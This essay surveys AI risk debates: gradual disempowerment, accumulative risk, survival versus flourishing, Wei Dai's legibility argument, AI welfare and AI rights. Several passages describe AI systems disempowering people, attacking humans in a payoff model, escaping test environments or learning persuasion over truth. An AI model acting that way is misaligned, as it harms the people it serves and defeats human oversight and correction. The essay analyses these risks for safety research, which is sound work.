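*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes research very different from most of what AI safety conferences publish. Researchers would measure how much influence people have left, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They would also study limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight or a ban on AI systems owning property. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to at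 best delay the loss of influence, because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. They also suggest AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, and research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human interests. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster with little serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organise, governments would take different paths and some trends would reverse. The paper borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland: new technology may open a door, but people decide whether to go through it. The anger about American data centres suggests that some resistance has already begun.

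The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that competition would gradually weaken it. But their argument is weakest where rivals can agree on common rules, and they don't estimate how likely that is. Resistance also wouldn't necessarily make the world safer. Jedlička expects that anticipating very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

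### Sudden and accumulating risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh presents a related idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

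Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are full of security holes, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people no longer believe official information. Governments can't cooperate, regional wars grow, and civilisation breaks down.

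In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes fragile and breaks, whereas in the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, it could keep growing richer while people matter less and less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two under "gradual loss of control". It describes a build-up of smaller disruptions, then traces a path from widespread use of AI to job losses to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is released, through how society uses it and supports people.

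To study accumulating risk, researchers would simulate how failures spread between systems such as electricity, finance and politics, and look for signs that a society is close to collapse. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system. A central authority would separately oversee the most advanced AI. Critics might object that the interactions are too complicated to predict, but Kasirzadeh replies that the model's complexity is a strength because the real world is complicated too. That justifies collecting the data, but a regulator would still need to know what level of distrust or unemployment is dangerous, which the paper leaves for later work.

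### Does this join present harms to existential ones?

Kasirzadeh hopes the idea can reconcile people who worry about present harms with people who worry about extinction. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". That contrast is too simple if harms accumulate, because surveillance and misinformation could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. Someone trying to prevent extinction would then have a reason to fund work on these problems now.

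But a collapse is existential only if it is permanent. To the objection that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, even over many centuries. The world also recovered from the pandemic's disruption. "Catastrophic" fits most versions of the 2040 story better than "existential", and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

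The term "existential" fits gradual disempowerment better, because people who have lost their economic value, the influence of their votes and any realistic means of revolt may be unable to regain power. However, gradual disempowerment is less closely linked to present harms. It depends mainly on AI that can replace people in most roles, and a chatbot that spreads false rumours today does little to bring that about.

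The argument connecting present harms to existential risk also covers only some of those harms. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and selects those that could weaken whole societies. The hospital algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care harmed people without obviously making a power grid or a parliament more fragile. Anyone who funds work on bias only to prevent collapse would probably rank that case low. Many AI ethics researchers would reject judging harms this way, because the patients had a right to equal treatment whether or not civilisation was at stake.

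The idea of accumulating risk is therefore most useful as a causal claim that researchers can investigate, namely that some harms may make later disasters more likely or harder to survive. If it covered every harm that might weaken society a little, nearly everything would count as an existential risk, and the term would no longer help anyone decide what to work on.

### Leaders' views after September 2026

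Paul Christiano provides the clearest sign of a change since the survey. In a 2019 essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, he considered sudden disempowerment unlikely and described a slower catastrophe in which AI systems pursued whatever people could measure. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He expects the danger to come from a rapid acceleration in what AI can do. According to AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*, he also thinks OpenAI is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

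Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects other warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. These warnings are weaker evidence of a change, because researchers had already expressed similar views. A leader could also become much more frightened of misaligned AI and still think the next researcher should work on coups.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. But in February, the leaders who wanted more work on misaligned AI were the ones who expected human-level AI soonest. If the events of the summer and autumn have led other leaders to expect it sooner, the small majority against that work may have reversed.

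## Whether questions of value and AI welfare can wait

A researcher can work on stopping AI systems from killing people without deciding what makes a life good or whether machines could have rights. Philosophers have argued for more than 2,000 years about what is good, and superintelligence may be less than 10 years away. Many people who put extinction first would therefore leave these questions until the danger has passed. However, the safety leaders in the February 2026 survey wanted more work on making the future better, which is hard to do without some idea of what would make it better.

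### The case for waiting

Bostrom argues that people who are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims should protect their ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open "option value". A homeowner who is unsure about selling can keep the house and decide next year, but may never get it back after selling. People who survive with mistaken values may still correct them, whereas extinction closes every option.

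Toby Ord turned this idea into a plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then enter a "long reflection", in which people would work out what kind of future would be best, and only then start to build it. People alive today would need to complete only the first stage.

The plan assumes that people can later revise the choices they make before the reflection. People can usually change laws and constitutions, but a superintelligence might protect its goals from change, and a dictator could use machines to enforce the same policies forever. AI also upsets the order of Ord's stages, because developers who build an aligned superintelligence to end the dangerous period have to give it some goals before the reflection begins. The superintelligence might then help people think, perhaps so quickly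 that the reflection would be short, but its goals could influence which arguments it offered them.

The plan also assumes that those in power will want to reflect. An essay from 80,000 Hours gives reasons to doubt this. People rarely consult moral philosophers about their own conduct, and many who come to believe they should give up meat or donate to effective charities don't do it. If AI advisers recommended something as strange as filling the universe with happy digital minds, world leaders would probably ignore them, even if the advice were right.

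This weakens the argument from option value, because the option would matter most under cruel or careless rulers, who would be least likely to use it. Thoughtful, well-meaning rulers would use it, but the future would probably go fairly well under them anyway. Survival is still necessary for reflection, but how much the option adds depends on who is in charge afterwards.

### Survival compared with the quality of the future

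The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, questions whether survival should take such clear priority. His essay *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first in a series from the research organisation Forethought, compares "surviving" with "flourishing". Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and flourishing means having a better future if humanity does avoid them.

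Let S be the chance of survival, and let F be the value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. A failure to survive counts as roughly zero. The expected value of the future is then S × F. MacAskill's illustration uses an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, figures he describes as close to his own views:

expected value now: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

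if survival were certain: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02

if the future were perfect: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72

If the risk of not surviving is 20%, and a future in which we survive would be 10% as good as it could be, then perfecting that future would add 36 times as much value as eliminating the risk. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The ratio depends heavily on the 10%. In general it is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which equals one when S and F are the same. The table shows the ratio for different values of S and F.

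| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from perfecting the future | Gain from securing survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

If the chance of extinction is 50%, as Geoffrey Irving estimates, and a future in which humanity survives is worth 10% of the best possible one, as MacAskill supposes, then the shortfall in value would be nine times as large a problem as extinction. At the level of risk that MIRI's leaders expect, the two problems would be about equally large. MacAskill also gives more extreme examples in the other direction, such as a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 1% of the best, which makes the ratio 9,801.

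MacAskill defends the low figure by arguing that the best futures are a narrow target and that future people probably won't home in on it. A world without poverty, disease or war might seem like a utopia and still fall far short of what is possible. But someone who thinks such a world would contain most of what matters could put F at 90%, and survival would then be the larger problem. MacAskill himself says people should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. That makes it hard to estimate what share of the best any other future would achieve.

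Someone who believes in the long reflection would also reject the 10%. Suppose survivors have a 50% chance of reflecting and reaching the best future, and otherwise reach one worth 10% as much. The average is then 55% of the best future's value, and the ratio falls from 36 to about three. So the dispute over MacAskill's figure is partly about whether people in power will reflect.

The factor of 36 also comes from comparing complete solutions, which no funder can buy. With MacAskill's figures, raising quality by one percentage point adds 0.008 to expected value, while raising the chance of survival by one point adds 0.001. Work on quality is then better only if a dollar raises survival by less than eight times as many points as it raises quality. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his view. He concludes that the two kinds of work are comparable in priority and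 does not claim that flourishing comes first.

He adds that preventing extinction may save a worse future than average, because a world that nearly destroys itself is likely to be badly coordinated. This would lower the value of survival work. He also thinks some work on flourishing is more neglected than survival work, because many people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe.

According to Forethought's later paper on Bostrom's rule, an exclusive focus on existential risk would be right if every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless, because avoiding the worthless ones would then be all that mattered. MacAskill's argument depends on there being a range of futures in between, and on people today being able to influence which of them happens.

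MacAskill's proposals don't require anyone to settle moral philosophy now. He wants to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. This resembles Ord's long reflection, but MacAskill wants people to start securing the conditions for reflection before the danger has passed, for example by preventing extreme concentrations of power, planning how to govern space, and deciding what rights digital beings should have.

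### Problems that decision-makers don't see

Wei Dai, a researcher who has long urged more philosophical work on AI, makes a different objection to waiting. His *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, from November 2025, calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. These leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem seems unsolved. "Illegible" problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without noticing that these problems remain.

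Suppose a company will release a superintelligence once it reliably refuses to help build weapons, which will take six more years of research. The system also reasons badly about ethics, which would take eight years to fix, but the company's executives don't recognise this as a danger. If extra researchers solve the weapons problem in four years, the company will release the system with four years of work left on the ethical problem instead of two. If someone persuades the executives that the ethical problem is serious, they will wait the full eight years.

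Wei Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems may do little to reduce existential risk, or may even increase it, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He also expects illegible problems to be neglected, because researchers and funders often have the same blind spots as policymakers. He reached this argument while wondering why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, when he had repeatedly asked for more philosophers in the field. He realised he wanted philosophers to work on the problems nobody else could see.

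Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists the tendency of people to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger that AI systems able to coordinate closely will concentrate resources and power. It also lists whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy, which he considers necessary for using them in safety research and for avoiding catastrophic mistakes later. Nobody can test a moral argument the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. Rewarding a system for arguments its trainers find convincing may make it more persuasive rather than better at philosophy, as happened in the experiment on human feedback that Bengio and colleagues describe.

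Several commenters dispute the assumption that leaders wait. One points out that the US Department of Defense announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competition to lead companies to deploy a system even if researchers clearly showed a 20% chance of catastrophe. If companies release their systems regardless, solving a visible problem makes them safer without bringing the release forward.

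OpenAI's pause over its Astra model gives each side some support. Better safeguards probably allowed an earlier release, but the pause in reinforcement learning lasted only two weeks. If leaders wait weeks rather than years for visible problems to be fixed, solving those problems leaves only slightly less time to work on hidden ones.

Wei Dai also considers a counterargument from Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve legible problems before they can solve less legible ones. For example, aligning today's chatbots might teach researchers how to supervise systems smarter than people. Wei Dai answers that even less legible problems may be safer and more valuable to work on. This answer is weak if those problems have prerequisites too. Legibility is also a matter of degree, and trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to explain it to others.

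Another commenter distrusts any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others might respond badly. Wei Dai replies that researchers who make AI more capable can use the same defence, saying that everyone eventually wants capable AI and that others should take care of deploying it safely.

One reader said the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about protecting against AI-assisted biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. These are among the most legible dangers, and if Wei Dai is wrong about how leaders behave, moving researchers away from them would leave people less protected. His advice to explain neglected problems is much safer, because it is useful whether or not leaders currently wait.

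### Whether AI systems have interests

Companies have already begun to act on the philosophical question of AI welfare. If an AI system can suffer or enjoy itself, it may be a "moral patient", a being whose interests count for their own sake. Many philosophers would link this status to consciousness. But in an 80,000 Hours interview presented by Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that a being that cannot be harmed or benefited might still matter because it is autonomous.

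AI systems' descriptions of themselves are unreliable evidence of whether they feel anything. Vox reports that Anthropic's Claude, when free to talk about anything, typically turns to the nature of its own existence and then to mystical themes, expressing awe and using Sanskrit phrases. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss attractor state". A model trained on human writing could produce such text without feeling anything.

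Anthropic has done the most visible work on AI welfare. In 2025 it started a research programme on model welfare, let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the models it retires. In its constitution for Claude, it treats the model's moral status as an open question. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* quotes a passage in which Anthropic apologises for any unnecessary harm to Claude, if Claude is a moral patient, and blames "competition, time and resource constraints, and scientific immaturity". Other companies have been more sceptical. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

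The measures that Anthropic has taken so far require few resources and leave people in control. Larger ones might conflict with safety research, which involves deceiving models in tests, changing their goals and shutting them down. If a model has interests, some of these practices may wrong it. A critic in *Sympathy for the Model, or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk* also thinks it is dangerous in itself for Claude's constitution to say that Claude may deserve moral weight, because this suggests to the model that it may be selfish, and the suggestion could be self-fulfilling.

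### Hendrycks's objection

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AI systems. He organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so this is a dispute among people who take the danger from AI seriously.

He is partly arguing against an idea in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for an imaginary being that gets far more well-being from resources than anyone else does. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be like this in several ways. They add that such minds could also have stronger claims to state aid and natural resources on many non-utilitarian moral views.

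Suppose the same resources could support either 8 billion people or 8 trillion digital minds, each as happy as a person if it can feel anything. Even with only a 1% chance that they can, the digital minds would count as 80 billion happy lives in expectation, 10 times the human total. Someone who maximised only expected well-being would choose the digital minds. Scarce resources that go to AI welfare can't go to people, a danger that *AI Sentience and Welfare Misalignment Risk* calls "welfare misalignment".

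Under Bostrom's definition, the replacement of humanity by worthy successors wouldn't necessarily be an existential catastrophe, and some people openly defend replacement. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay depends on assumptions that aren't strictly utilitarian, since AI systems that replaced humanity might have valuable lives. These examples don't show that the view guides decisions at any leading AI company.

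Hendrycks proposes a different ethics. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, has each agent add up the well-being of all beings, weighted by how closely each one is connected to the agent's own pattern of information:

value of an outcome = Σ c × w

Here w is a being's well-being and c is its connectedness to the agent. If a person gave a close relative a weight of 0.5 and a distant digital mind a weight of 0.0001, it would take 5,000 equally happy digital minds to outweigh the relative. This makes it harder for huge numbers of strange minds to override human interests. But *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, under this theory, if an enormous number of copies of a suffering man already existed, creating 100 quadrillion more would hardly be bad, because the copies would share a fixed amount of concern.

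### Answers to Hendrycks

Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum discussion of the article, reply that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian also has reasons to want people to survive and stay in control, since AI systems might feel nothing, might suffer, or might build a bad future. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, which probably wouldn't include anyone's happiness, so even someone who wanted a universe of blissful machines would have to solve alignment first.

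One commenter objects that Hendrycks treats impartial concern as mistaken because its conclusion is unwelcome. Impartial concern would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they would have found unwelcome too. The objection is fair as philosophy, but the practical danger remains. A small group at an AI company could be sincerely impartial, wrong about whether its machines are happy, and able to act before anyone corrected it.

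Someone concerned about AI welfare need not favour replacing people. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and people keep the rest. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting it, and people could still be very rich if digital minds had made the economy vastly larger. But someone would have to enforce the compromise, and people with 0.01% of the resources might be unable to.

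Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are concerned about both AI welfare and loss of control. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they care about the welfare of all minds, including those that run on transistors. They oppose rushing to build superintelligence partly because they think it would ruin the hope of a good future shared with such minds. Uncertainty about AI welfare is also a reason not to rush, since a company can't mistreat or lose control of a system it hasn't built.

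Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further and argue that giving AI systems some rights would protect people. They expect highly capable AI systems to have goals that conflict with those of humans, and under present law neither side can rely on the other to leave it alone. The invented payoffs below illustrate the problem.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
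| **People leave AI alone** | 3 each | People 0, AI 5 |
| **People attack** | People 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get from peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can trade. If years of trade add 4 to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff rises to 7, more than the 5 from a successful attack. Each side then has a reason to keep the peace, provided it expects the other to do so.

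Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only while people have something worth buying. A superintelligence that could do everything people do, more cheaply, might gain more from taking their resources than from trading with them. Property rights could also speed up gradual disempowerment, which is why Kulveit and colleagues suggest studying a ban on AI systems owning property. The proposal does answer the claim that concern for AI interests must endanger people, but it could make a peaceful loss of power more likely even if it reduces the risk of violent conflict.

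### Questions that control already raises

Some safety work needs little philosophy. Engineers can stop a model from breaking out of a test environment without knowing whether happiness is the only good. MacAskill's argument doesn't require anyone to decide whether objective moral facts exist. Developers can also leave open what the best future would be, as long as people can still change their minds.

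But any AI system under control is controlled by somebody. A developer who wants a "corrigible" system, one that accepts correction, has to specify who may correct it, whether that is the user, the company, a government or some wider public. The developer also has to specify what happens when they disagree and which orders are illegitimate. Without such rules, the system can't distinguish a lawful instruction from one that begins a coup.

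A developer who wants a system to act on people's values must also choose whose values count. Yudkowsky once proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a superintelligence would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. *Taking into account sentient non-humans in AI* proposes extending this to every sentient being, including animals and any digital minds, to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Under the original proposal, a hen's suffering would matter only if better-informed people would care about it, whereas the extension would count the hen's interests directly. It would also count the interests of trillions of digital minds, which raises Hendrycks's worry again. Excluding these beings is also a moral choice, and a superintelligence might make it permanent.

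Developers also need to define manipulation, because a system that always does what people want could satisfy them by changing what they want. A rule against this has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The long reflection depends on the same distinction, because people who reflect with the help of AI systems need to know that their conclusions are their own.
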